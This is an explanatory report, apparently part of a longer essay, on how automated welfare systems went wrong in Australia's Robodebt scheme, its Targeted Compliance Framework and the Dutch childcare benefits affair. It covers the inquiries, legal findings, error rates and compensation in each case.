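When a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, Human Services recalculated it as zero, which removed the reason for a hearing. Government lawyers warned in March that she had a good case. The government took five months to send the question to the Solicitor-General, who gives its most authoritative legal advice. His opinion, which arrived on 24 September, was that averaged wages could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income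 over exactly the dates the employer had reported.

Another recipient, Deanna Amato, had brought a similar case in June. The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts solely from averages, and settled with her shortly afterwards. As part of the settlement, the Federal Court declared that averaged wage data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Because the government had conceded, it never had to defend averaging at a full hearing.

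### What the surviving documents could prove

The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Even so, its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, explains that direct evidence of what happened was "so lacking" that the Commission had to quote emails and briefs at length. The Commission compared successive drafts, established who had received each one, and asked what a reader with that person's knowledge must have understood.

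Emails showed that Withnell had received the objections from Social Services and sent them to two colleagues marked "DO NOT FORWARD". He had helped to write the proposal for Cabinet, and he told the hearings that he had understood the advice throughout. The Royal Commission concluded that he had set out to mislead Cabinet.

The Royal Commission relied more on inference in the case of Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services. Drafts of the proposal had gone to her office's email address, and her staff routinely printed documents for her. Campbell accepted that the final text was likely to mislead Cabinet, but called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Commission found that implausible for someone so experienced and concluded that she had known the text was misleading and kept quiet.

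Morrison's signature on the February brief proved that he had received the warning about legislation. He said officials had told him averaging was an established practice, but the Royal Commission rejected this as untrue. It found that he had not asked why the warning had disappeared and had therefore allowed Cabinet to be misled.

The Royal Commission could not fully trace other parts of the process. Officials from the two departments discussed the plan at several meetings in October 2014, but nobody took minutes. An officer admitted removing the reference to averaging from the Cabinet proposal, and said that one of two senior colleagues had told him to. The Royal Commission could not conclude that he meant to mislead anyone. In November 2015 Withnell stopped a written brief on the pilot's results from going to Campbell. The Royal Commission could not establish whether someone had told Campbell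 the results in person or nobody had told her at all.

There is a similar gap in the record of the consultancy PwC's work. Human Services hired PwC in 2017 to help repair the scheme, and PwC had almost finished a critical report when the work ended. The department paid in full without receiving the report. The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had decided that it should not be delivered, to protect the department's reputation and her own. In 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission demanded any record of an instruction not to deliver the report. According to its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), PwC produced eight documents, none of which contained a record of such an instruction.

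Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address these gaps. The Commission recommended that officials attach to a Cabinet proposal any legal advice that bears on whether the law must change, and that they record their reasons for leaving any advice in draft. It also recommended that the Ombudsman log all communications with a department under investigation.

### Removing the human element

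The Royal Commission blamed the automation as well as the policy. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's view that the initial automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Some of this harm came from ordinary faults in the program. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice if an employer's name was written in two different ways. Human Services had not tested the screens on members of the public, and at times the site stopped working.

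Automation also increased the number of people affected. Human Services used to pick the files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment, about 20,000 a year, and an officer would investigate each one. The online system sent that many letters in a week.

Human involvement alone did not make the debts lawful, though. Caseworkers had raised debts from averaged wages by hand in 2015. In 2017, after public criticism, the minister added a manual step before the system could average anyone's wages. Over the next three financial years, averaging was still used in between 52% and 66% of debts. In the older reviews, an officer had looked through the file, contacted the recipient and, if the figures still did not agree, required the employer to provide pay details. Robodebt removed that investigation, and having staff do the averaging did not restore it.

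The Royal Commission's remark is therefore compatible with blaming the policy. The policy made each averaged debt unlawful, while automation multiplied the number of debts and added other errors. The policy and the automation are hard to separate because the promised savings depended on handling reviews with almost no staff. That part of the plan also failed, and the department had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with the people who needed help.

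The person accused now had to disprove the debt, whoever ran the calculation. Human Services asked for details of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others would not help. The letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us" but did not invoke any legal power that would have obliged people to answer.

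Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts people no longer checked. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to reply online. Those who did reply could still be assessed wrongly. The site asked them to confirm their employer and their earnings for the period, and many did because the annual total was correct. Nobody warned them that the system would then average that total.

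The person in the worked example would have owed nothing if they had produced payslips, so averaging alone did not create the final debt. The debt also depended on a second rule, which let Human Services act on an average unless the recipient provided better evidence. That rule came from the policy too, so it strengthens the case against the people who designed the scheme. The missing telephone number and the lack of any explanation of the calculation in the debt notices are faults in the notice layer. They help to explain why people paid debts they could have disproved.

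Even the department's success rate depended on this second rule. Human Services said that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. Neither figure measures how often the department was right, because the 80% included debts based only on an average. Under the next version of the scheme, the department raised no debt against about 48% of people who received a first letter.

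### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission put its recommendations for further investigation in a sealed chapter. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: Withnell, Campbell, Morrison, Serena Wilson, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. Wilson and Halbert were senior officials at Social Services during the Ombudsman's inquiry, and Musolino was the chief lawyer at Human Services.

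In April 2024 the anti-corruption body decided not to investigate any of the six people referred to it. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the body found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and that this amounted to officer misconduct. An independent reviewer, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals and recommended investigating all six. Investigators held private hearings on 35 days in 2025 and questioned 39 people, including the six.

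The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), it blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to see that the advice was misleading.

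Two inquiries working largely from the same documents thus disagreed about four of the six people. Their questions differed slightly, since the second had to decide whether each person's conduct met a statutory definition of corruption. The inquiries agreed on whether averaging complied with the Act, but both also judged what individuals had known and intended, which is much harder to establish.

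The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It had reached its findings on the balance of probabilities, and the law did not allow a criminal court to hear key admissions they had made during the investigation. The federal police, the Australian Public Service Commission and the heads of several departments had received other referrals. The Attorney-General told parliament in March 2026 that all of these investigations were over, and the government released the sealed chapter. In 2017 the government had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account, although she had agreed to pay in instalments. She told reporters that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

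### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of a class action brought by recipients. The government then agreed to refund every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging. About 381,000 people received A$746 million, and the government cancelled a further A$1.751 billion in uncollected debts. These totals do not measure how much people were overcharged, because some did owe money and got it back anyway. Averaging had made it impossible to tell who they were without a proper review of each case. The government settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start.

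The scheme was meant to save A$4.77 billion. The Attorney-General's Department puts the actual savings at A$406 million and the cost of running and then winding up the scheme at A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million.

A later agreement, the Knox settlement, provides compensation on top of the refunds. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, and that the government expected to pay them before the end of 2026. The people who represented the group in court will receive between A$20,000 and A$25,000.

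Without a change in the law, compensation for a wrongful welfare debt could have counted as income and reduced the recipient's current benefits. Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill on 17 September 2026, and it received royal assent the next day. According to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), the Act excludes the payments from the income tests for social security and veterans' benefits. It also prevents the government from recovering earlier benefits from the compensation.

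## Fault in turning law into code: Australia's job-seeker penalties

Robodebt's designers planned a method that the Act did not permit. Errors can also arise when the statute is sound and nobody means to depart from it. An agency has to update its business rules and code whenever the statute changes, and it can make mistakes in doing so. People who locate the fault in this step argue that it is unusually easy to miss, because neither a lawyer reading the Act nor a programmer testing the code against its specification would find anything wrong. Finding the error requires comparing the Act with the code.

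The best evidence for this view is the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which Australia penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. In April 2022 parliament changed one word in the section on cancelling payments for repeated failures. Nobody updated the program, which matched the old wording, so every cancellation under that section from then on was unlawful.

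### Demerits, zones and penalties

The framework began on 1 July 2018. Most unemployed people on benefits must agree to a job plan, apply for jobs and attend appointments, duties known as mutual obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy and runs the computer system. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties. Contractors called providers set most people's tasks and report those who miss them.

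| Zone | Who is in it | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Everyone at the start | A missed task can suspend the payment and, without a valid reason, earns a demerit |
| Warning | People with one to five demerits | The provider reviews the person's tasks after three demerits, and Services Australia does so after five |
| Penalty | People with five demerits whom Services Australia has found capable of their tasks | The person loses one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second, and the third cancels the payment |

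Someone whose payment is cancelled must wait four weeks and apply again. A person in the Penalty Zone returns to the Green Zone after three months without a failure.

In the Penalty Zone, a Services Australia officer investigates each failure that a provider reports and decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the person did not, the officer records the failure and the system applies the penalty.

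Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a review for the department, reports that about 640,000 people had mutual obligations in an average month of the last quarter of 2024. About 193,000 of them received a demerit during that quarter.

### From "must" to "may"

Until 8 April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act provided that the Secretary, the head of the department, "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if the person had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. On that date, "must" became "may". As in Ruth's statute, "may" created a discretion, so after rejecting an excuse, the decision-maker also had to consider whether a penalty was the right response. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

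The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) found that the system did not allow for this step. As soon as an officer recorded a third failure, the system cancelled the payment, as it had before the amendment. Officers did not consider whether to use the discretion either, because the agencies had not changed their procedures.

The code was therefore only part of the problem. A new screen with an option not to cancel would have achieved little if officers did not know they had a choice, and training them would have achieved little while the system cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded a failure. Either omission alone was enough to make a cancellation unlawful, so the but-for test identifies neither as a cause, as with the two wrong numbers in Ruth's case.

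Australian courts have not settled whether a program may ever exercise a discretion. The agencies could not rely on that uncertainty, because no program or person had exercised the discretion at issue.

The agencies made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the Secretary paused them on 4 July 2024. Some copies of the Ombudsman's report print 964 as "9642" because a footnote number has merged with the figure. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of people using the providers' services.

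Another 45 people lost their payments under a different section, 42AM, which covers people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. The Secretary had paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024, but the system kept cancelling payments until December. The instruction was clear, but the department could not make its system follow it. Deloitte recommended rebuilding the system in separate modules so that the Secretary could switch off one kind of penalty without affecting the others.

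### What each team assumed

The department told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", so nobody had planned any changes. Its policy team, which had instructed its lawyers on the bill, thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. According to the department, the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". The lawyers had drafted a discretion, but their colleagues expected the program to carry on as before.

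Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021 its staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. They met with the department four days later. Afterwards the department wrote that the bill would support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. Services Australia could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that conclusion. The bill went to parliament a month after the meeting.

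These exchanges weaken the claim that the fault arose purely in translation. The policy team wanted no change in practice but sponsored a law that required one, so one could instead blame the drafting. If the bill had kept "must", the program would have stayed lawful on this point. The government also explained the bill inconsistently, describing a broad discretion but expecting no change to processes. But parliament had enacted "may", and the agencies had to apply it whatever the policy team had intended.

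As a safeguard, the same Act also required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as fairness and transparency in digital employment services. The department drafted one but delayed issuing it after the Robodebt Royal Commission, so that it would fit with wider government work on automated decisions. More than three years after the Act took effect, the Secretary had still not issued it.

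The agencies' routine checks could not have caught the error. The department tested whether the system followed its business rules, and the Ombudsman found no assurance that these tests compared the system with the law. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported its officers' decisions, but it had already assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. In September 2023 external lawyers noticed the problem while advising the department on something else.

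The department then took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. It received draft advice in March 2024 but let the cancellations continue until July. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had left job seekers to bear the risk instead of bearing it itself.

### Comparing 368 rules with the code

In December 2024, the department commissioned Deloitte to review whether the framework was working as the law and policy required. Deloitte could not assure the department that it was, and identified the main cause as a lack of traceability. Traceability means having a documented link from a decision back through the code and business rule to the law that permits it.

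Deloitte's reviewers compared 368 business rules with the code and with their basis in law or policy.

| Result | Rules | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully met | 83 | 22.6% | The rule has a clear basis in law or policy, and the code applies it |
| Partly met | 192 | 52.2% | The code applies only part of the rule, or law and policy do not fully support it |
| Not met | 62 | 16.8% | Law and policy do not support the rule, or the reviewers could not find it in the code |
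| No evidence | 31 | 8.4% | Neither documents nor code show whether the system applies the rule |

"Not met" covers two opposite faults, so these results do not mean that three-quarters of the rules were unlawful. A rule with no basis in law could penalise someone without authority, while a lawful rule missing from the code could deny someone a protection. The department's documents also mixed rules about job seekers with technical rules that kept the system running. A legal requirement that nobody had written down as a business rule would not appear among the 368.

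Deloitte warned that the comparison was partly subjective, because reviewers often had no document linking a rule to its source and had to judge the match themselves. It asked readers to treat the results as qualitative. The results are good evidence that the department could not show its code followed the law, but weaker evidence of how often the code departed from it.

The department had difficulty explaining individual cases. To find out why the system had penalised someone, staff had to work backwards from the code and the case records. An internal document listed 41 key decisions in the process. A program made 30 of them alone and strongly influenced another seven, leaving four mainly to people. Senior officials responsible for the framework pointed the reviewers to human checks described in the policy documents, and as late as May 2025 were unaware that the system did not work as those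 documents described.

Deloitte also reported that it received no record of any human decision, even where the Act required an official to be satisfied of something before imposing a penalty. However, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) explains that Services Australia officers must record their reasons and evidence when they reject an excuse. The Ombudsman's staff watched recordings of four such investigations. Some human decisions were therefore recorded, but by a different agency from the one Deloitte was reviewing. Neither inquiry reported a record of anyone considering whether cancellation was appropriate.

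Deloitte calls the lack of traceability "overwhelmingly" the most significant root cause. The lack of traceability better explains why the cancellation error persisted than how it began. A register linking the cancellation rule to section 42AF(2) would have pointed staff to that rule when the section changed. But Services Australia had asked about the word at issue without a register, and the agencies still decided that nothing needed to change.

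The state of the code made later mistakes more likely. Programmers often wrote new policies and urgent fixes directly into the code instead of updating the separate store of rules the system was designed to use. Some made changes without consulting the policy or legal teams. Automated tests covered less than half of the code in key parts of the compliance system, and technical staff told Deloitte they could not predict the full effect of a fix. Deloitte accepted that the department had lacked money for maintenance, but did not think this fully explained the lack of direction.

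### Three "defects"

Separately from the unlawful cancellations, the department announced three sets of errors in the system, which it called defects. They affected 1,326 people.

| Found | People affected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1,165 | Two errors kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long |
| February 2024 | 73 | The repair of those errors left some people in the Penalty Zone after a demerit had been removed |
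| May 2024 | 88 | People entered the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing whether they could do their tasks |

Deloitte thought the word "defect" imprecise because it suggests that a program has failed to do what its designers specified. Deloitte traced the problems to a poor initial translation of the framework's rules into system logic, which meant the program was correctly following a faulty design. The distinction affects where to look for more errors, because testing a program against its design will not reveal a mistake in the design.

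Deloitte's objection fits the errors found in February 2024 less well than the other two sets. Those errors came from a faulty repair, and elsewhere Deloitte attributes them to the department's management and coding practices. "Defect" seems a fair description of the errors that affected those 73 people.

The two reviews also disagree about the two errors that affected 1,165 people. Deloitte states that both had been in the system since 2018 and went undetected for more than five years. According to the Ombudsman's chronology, the department's IT staff identified one error in April 2020, and the other followed a policy change in December 2020. The department's other checks uncovered the wrong penalties only in July 2023, and it released repairs that August and September. If the Ombudsman's dates are right, the earlier error persisted for three years because nobody repaired it, and comparing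 the rules with the code would have told the IT staff nothing new about it.

### What 99.9% accuracy leaves out

Deloitte also calculated that the system handled more than 99.9% of cases without an identified error. Deloitte compared this with research suggesting that people processing data by hand get about 93.5% to 95% right, and on this basis argued against suspending the whole framework.

The error rate depends on what counts as a case. Counting the 640,000 people in the system in one month, 1,326 errors give a rate of about 0.2%, or an accuracy of 99.8%. Deloitte also gives an error rate below 0.01%, which requires counting each person again every month. That makes 38.4 million cases over five years and an error rate of about 0.003%. But most people face no financial penalty in a given month, so the system could get every such penalty wrong and still have a low error rate.

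The 1,326 people exclude the 964 whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, and the later 45. For cancellations under section 42AF(2), the error rate between April 2022 and July 2024 was 100%. The comparison with people is also weak, because the research Deloitte cites is about spreadsheet mistakes, not decisions about someone's income.

Above all, the calculation includes only errors that somebody noticed. Deloitte called it a "detected" error rate and expected the system to contain more errors that had not been found. In September 2024 the department discovered another one. When people had 28 days to get back in touch, the system started counting too early and gave them two days too few. The Ombudsman's December report noted concerns about cancellations of this kind and cited a *Guardian* analysis that found more than 300,000 people had had their payments illegally cancelled. The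 Ombudsman did not examine that figure, but if it is roughly right, the known errors are a small fraction of the total.

### False citations in Deloitte's report

Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. In August a journalist told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that some of the works cited in the report did not exist. Emails the department released under freedom of information law show that Deloitte had repeatedly cited a book on welfare administration, but the legal scholar named as its author, Lisa Burton Crawford, confirmed she had never written it. They also show that Deloitte had attributed a quotation to the judge in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case that did not appear in the judge's orders.

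Before publication, on 1 July, a department official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems in the footnotes, most of them broken links, but did not notice the invented works. After the journalist's enquiry, department staff checked the citations one by one and marked dozens for review.

Deloitte said in a draft press statement that "the content of each article referenced is accurate" and that a few titles had not matched their sources. Some of the cited works did not exist, so their content could not be accurate. The department's official declined to comment on the statement or approve it.

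Deloitte issued a new version on 26 September that corrected the citations and the account of Amato's case and revised some wording. Deloitte said the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. The new version keeps the comparison of 368 rules, the interviews with staff, the review of the code and the criticism of the word "defect".

Keeping those findings was reasonable because the false citations mostly supported general passages about administrative law and good regulation, while the comparison of rules came from the department's own documents and code. But the errors make Deloitte's work harder to trust, and readers can't fully check it because the interview records and many of the internal documents are not public.

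Deloitte also used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to help assess whether the code could be traced to the department's requirements, but it describes the comparison of rules as manual. The note on the new version gives no cause for the false citations, so the use of GPT-4o on the code does not show that a model invented them. Its use is a reason to want a second check of the code analysis, separate from the false citations.

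The broader conclusion, that neither the original 2018 framework nor the 2022 changes properly implemented the law in decisions and the computer system, would stand even if many of the 368 classifications were wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman established the cancellation error mainly from the agencies' own answers and emails. Deloitte and the department's own legal review also reached the broader conclusion. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the department acknowledged a "clear consistency of views" among the three and accepted all the recommendations addressed to it.

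### Who would have lost their payment anyway

The department began contacting the 964 people in June 2025. Nobody had used the discretion in their cases. The department applied a but-for test, deciding to compensate only those whose payments would have continued if someone had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December it had recommended compensation for 651 people and, with Services Australia, had paid 604 of them a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each.

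The test was hard to apply fairly because nobody had asked at the time whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances. Providers' records of those circumstances often had little detail. People the department refused could send more information, but they had to find evidence about events up to three years old. The department did not tell them in its first letter when or why it had cancelled their payment.

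In the December report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair. The agencies had cut off each person unlawfully, whatever a proper decision would have been, and their own delay had made evidence harder to find. The Ombudsman thought the department should have asked people about all their losses, including stress, before deciding what to pay.

The same report shows that much went wrong before the system cancelled anything. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone and overturned 27%, often because the person had been ill or had confused one requirement with another. Between July and September 2024, it assessed 3,820 people whose demerits had brought them to the edge of the Penalty Zone and found that 51% could not do the tasks in their job plans. In most of those cases the person had disclosed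 something new, though the Ombudsman pointed out that people may already have told their provider things the provider did not record.

Translating the Act into code perfectly would not have corrected these reports. An officer who can spare someone a penalty still needs to know about the illness or the mistaken date. The Ombudsman thought some of the 964 people might have had a different outcome if anyone had reviewed their provider's earlier decisions.

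### Penalties resume

By March 2025 the Secretary had paused four kinds of penalty while the reviews continued. According to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), the department announced on 19 October 2026 that powers to cancel payments would return a week later. The centre, a campaign group, issued its response with four other organisations. All five belong to the reference group that the department consults about the framework, and they objected that the department had not answered their questions.

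They also pointed out that the agencies had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause. Section 42AF(2) accounts for only 985 cancellations in more than two years, so nearly all of the 80,000 must have come under other sections.

The penalties resumed on 26 October despite these warnings, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre said that the system could again cancel a payment completely without human oversight, and that the minister, Amanda Rishworth, had refused to say she was confident the system was lawful. The Ombudsman had recommended in August 2025 that cancellations under section 42AF(2) not resume until the Secretary was satisfied that the agencies had corrected the errors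 and that their policies, processes and systems would keep future cancellations lawful.

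## Fault in data, scores and labels: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

A program can apply the right rule and still reach a wrong result if its information is wrong, as happened with Ruth's wages. An office can also misread a mark that another office put on someone's file. People who locate the fault in this layer argue that a recorded suspicion comes to look like a fact as it passes from one office or program to the next.

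The Dutch childcare benefits affair supports this view best. A risk-detection algorithm chose which applications staff would check, partly by nationality, and staff decided what to do about them. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives the algorithm a larger role, saying that it wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. A fraud register and the labels that went with it provide better evidence of harm from misread data.

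The Netherlands introduced the childcare benefit in 2005. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the benefit repays working or studying parents between a third and 96% of the cost of registered childcare, with the highest share going to those on low incomes. The tax administration's benefits department paid the money in advance and worked out the final amount afterwards. Parents who had received too much had to pay back the difference.

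### How the model chose cases

From April 2013 to November 2019, the department ran its risk classification model every month before paying childcare and rent benefits. *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), a study by the consultancy PwC, describes the aim as catching errors before they led to repayments. The department finished the model in a hurry because parliament wanted action after news broke in 2013 that a group of Bulgarians had used false addresses to claim benefits.

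Staff gave the model a list of indicators and examples of applications they had found correct or incorrect. The model calculated which indicators and threshold values best separated the two groups. According to the finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), the model identified only correlations. Nobody established in advance whether an indicator was related to the cause of errors. Staff regularly added examples, so the weights could change from month to month.

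The meaning of some indicators also depended on others. Two people registered at one address might be a lone parent and a child, or two adults without children, who would seldom claim for childcare. The model therefore considered the number of residents together with the number of children. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

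The department sent its reviewers as many of the highest-scoring applications as they could handle that month. No fixed score triggered a check. The department left out applications that had not changed, that it had checked recently, or that were already the subject of an objection.

Selection immediately suspended payments only for new applications. When someone already receiving a benefit reported a change, the department kept paying the old amount until the review was over, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) by Dienst Toeslagen, as the benefits department is now called. Amnesty writes that selection immediately suspended payments, without making this distinction.

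Reviewers could approve an application without investigating it. Otherwise they asked for evidence, such as proof that the parent had paid their share of the childcare costs. They saw neither the score nor the reasons for it, but they knew it was high. Staff told PwC that reviewers may have searched the evidence more carefully to confirm the risk.

### Nationality as an indicator

One of the model's several dozen indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax administration. By then the department had abandoned the model because it did not comply with European data protection law.

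Amnesty International concluded from the authority's report and parliamentary papers that the model amounted to racial profiling. The government replied that taking account of citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, since whether someone is a Dutch citizen is a fact about their nationality.

It is harder to establish how much the indicator raised a particular person's score. Amnesty describes a model that added up points, in which case anyone with the weights could calculate the indicator's contribution. But the Ministry of Finance says that removing one indicator changed the effect of the others, so nobody can isolate that contribution.

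The evidence about groups is firmer. In April 2022 the department's own analysis found that another indicator, "leeftijd-BSN" (age and citizen service number), also had a discriminatory effect. It may have stood in for migration, because people who move to the Netherlands as adults receive their number later in life. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. Deleting the citizenship question might therefore not have ended the discrimination.

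Officials also searched by nationality without the model, which needed only an ordinary database query. According to Amnesty, the data protection authority found that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

### What happened to the selected applications

PwC counted what followed for every application the model sent to reviewers between 2014 and 2019.

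| | Childcare | Rent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent for manual handling | 26,054 | 66,828 | 92,882 |
| Investigated | 20,650 | 55,572 | 76,222 |
| Benefit lowered | 16,336 | 45,255 | 61,591 |
| Benefit raised | 1,814 | 4,115 | 5,929 |
| Applicant later in the fraud register | 1,208 | 515 | 1,723 |
| Applicant later given the "intent or gross negligence" label | 2,751 | 599 | 3,350 |

Of the selected applications, 28% were for childcare benefit and 72% for rent benefit. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) to parliament states that reviewers lowered over two thirds of these applications. PwC's totals give 66.3%, just under two thirds.

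This percentage does not measure how often the model was right. Some reductions were plainly correct, for example when someone had claimed rent benefit for a home that did not qualify. But reviewers could cancel a year's childcare benefit over a small mistake, and that counted as a reduction too. PwC credits the checks with sparing more than 60,000 people from having to repay benefits later, which assumes that the reductions were justified.

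About 11% of the childcare applications were followed by an intent label, compared with 1% of the rent applications. The government could not say whether these labels came from the model's selections, because other checks could lead to the same label. The number of labels is also uncertain. Dienst Toeslagen reports 3,085 for childcare and 612 for rent, or 3,697 in all, 347 more than PwC found.

Bouwmeester's estimate of 26,000 people and the 26,054 childcare applications in the table measure different things and are close only by coincidence. The model selected more than 80,000 people across both benefits, of whom the government had recognised about 5,500 as victims of the affair by January 2024. Amnesty reports that 19,000 parents had already received compensation by mid-2021, so the model had probably selected fewer than a third of the recognised victims.

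The department found the others by checking parents who claimed large amounts, and by investigating childcare providers it suspected of organising fraud and demanding evidence from the parents who used them. In 2021 the ministry told parliament that these group investigations had not used the model. PwC later found that risk scores had helped the department decide to open three of them, and that staff had named the scores as a reason in the paperwork for two more. One of those two went ahead with 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit. PwC had documents from 142 group investigations, so the scores played a small part overall.

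### How old suspicions trained the model

The Ministerie van Financiën disclosed that the model's first examples, in 2013, came from the predecessor of the department's fraud register. Staff had checked and corrected these cases. Later examples came from reviews, including those of people on a monitoring list, whom the department checked every time they applied for a benefit or reported a change.

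The model therefore learned from the department's own judgements. If a reviewer rejected an application because a parent had paid slightly too little, that application could become an example of an incorrect one, and similar parents would then score higher. An incorrect application is not necessarily dishonest, but a parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that the department had blurred this distinction.

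Nobody has measured how strongly this loop affected the scores. The department says it cannot reconstruct the model's selections, so an investigator cannot rerun a parent's case to check whether the model would still select it without the disputed examples.

### The fraud register and the monitoring list

The register was called FSV, a Dutch abbreviation for "fraud signalling facility". The tax administration used it from 2013 until February 2020, when it concluded that FSV broke data protection law and switched it off. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) examined what happened to the 9,084 people whom the benefits department entered in FSV between 2014 and 2019. PwC studied 450 of their files and scaled up the results, so many of its figures are estimates. PwC did not assess whether the department had been right to suspect anyone.

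About 70% of the entries were reports of possible fraud, from inside the tax administration, from other agencies or from the public. Another 20% were requests for information, and PwC could not find the origin of the remaining 10%. FSV was built for the tax side of the organisation and had no category for benefits. The department filed almost everything that was not a fraud report under "information requests". A person could end up in the register for phoning to ask how long a review would take because they were running out of money, or for reporting that a stranger had claimed benefits in their name.

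Staff put 4,343 of the 9,084 people on the monitoring list, where they stayed for an average of 4.8 years. The computer normally processed a change in income or childcare hours almost at once. For people on the list, a reviewer had to approve the change, and 3,849 people waited more than 30 days for at least one such decision. The ministry could not explain why staff had listed some people in the register and not others.

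People often stayed on the department's lists after it cleared them of suspicion. The department concluded that about 1,200 of the 9,084 people had received the right benefits, but it left about 400 of them on the monitoring list. It removed the register entries of only 21 people. About 4,500 employees could read the register in its early years, and they could copy an entry into a Word document at the press of a button. The register kept no log, so nobody can trace who viewed, changed or exported an entry.

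These findings are the strongest evidence that the data were at fault. The register still listed suspicions that the department had resolved, and it mixed them with ordinary questions from the public. But the register cannot account for most of the affair. Even if all 9,084 people had been innocent childcare claimants, they would make up only about a third of Bouwmeester's 26,000, and many of them were claiming other benefits.

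### The 1x1 box and the intent label

The most damaging misreading came when people tried to repay. The department let them spread a debt over 24 months, and those who could not afford the instalments could ask for a plan based on what they could pay. After 24 months the tax administration stopped pursuing the rest, though it could still deduct money from their benefits for another three years.

For example, a parent who owes €9,600 and can spare €50 a month would pay €1,200 over two years under a personal plan. The standard arrangement would cost €400 a month, eight times what the parent can afford.

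Each entry in the register had a box marked "1x1", the name of a team of debt collectors who handled cases outside the automatic process. The benefits department ticked the box to signal possible fraud, but the collectors read a tick as proven fraud and refused personal repayment plans because of it. They could also refuse to take part in a voluntary debt settlement, in which all of a person's creditors agree to accept what the person can pay.

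The department ticked the box for 4,108 people. The rate was 57% for entries about childcare benefit and 21% for entries about rent. PwC estimated that about 1,000 people had both a tick and a refusal. It thought the tick had probably caused some of the refusals, but could not establish this for each person because the collectors may have had other reasons to refuse.

The proper test for refusing a plan was whether the debt arose from the person's "intent or gross negligence". From 2017 the collectors were supposed to ask the benefits department's fraud team, but when busy they sometimes looked for the 1x1 tick themselves. Staff also confused two legal tests with almost the same name. The first was whether someone had deliberately or carelessly made a false claim, which could justify a fine. The second was whether the person was to blame for the debt. PwC estimates that the department gave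 about 1,000 people the label under the second test with no report on file to justify it.

Sometimes the department assigned the intent label without investigating whether parents were to blame. Amnesty International reports that parents whom the department had marked as fraudsters received the label automatically if they had to repay more than €3,000. The department had set this threshold to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

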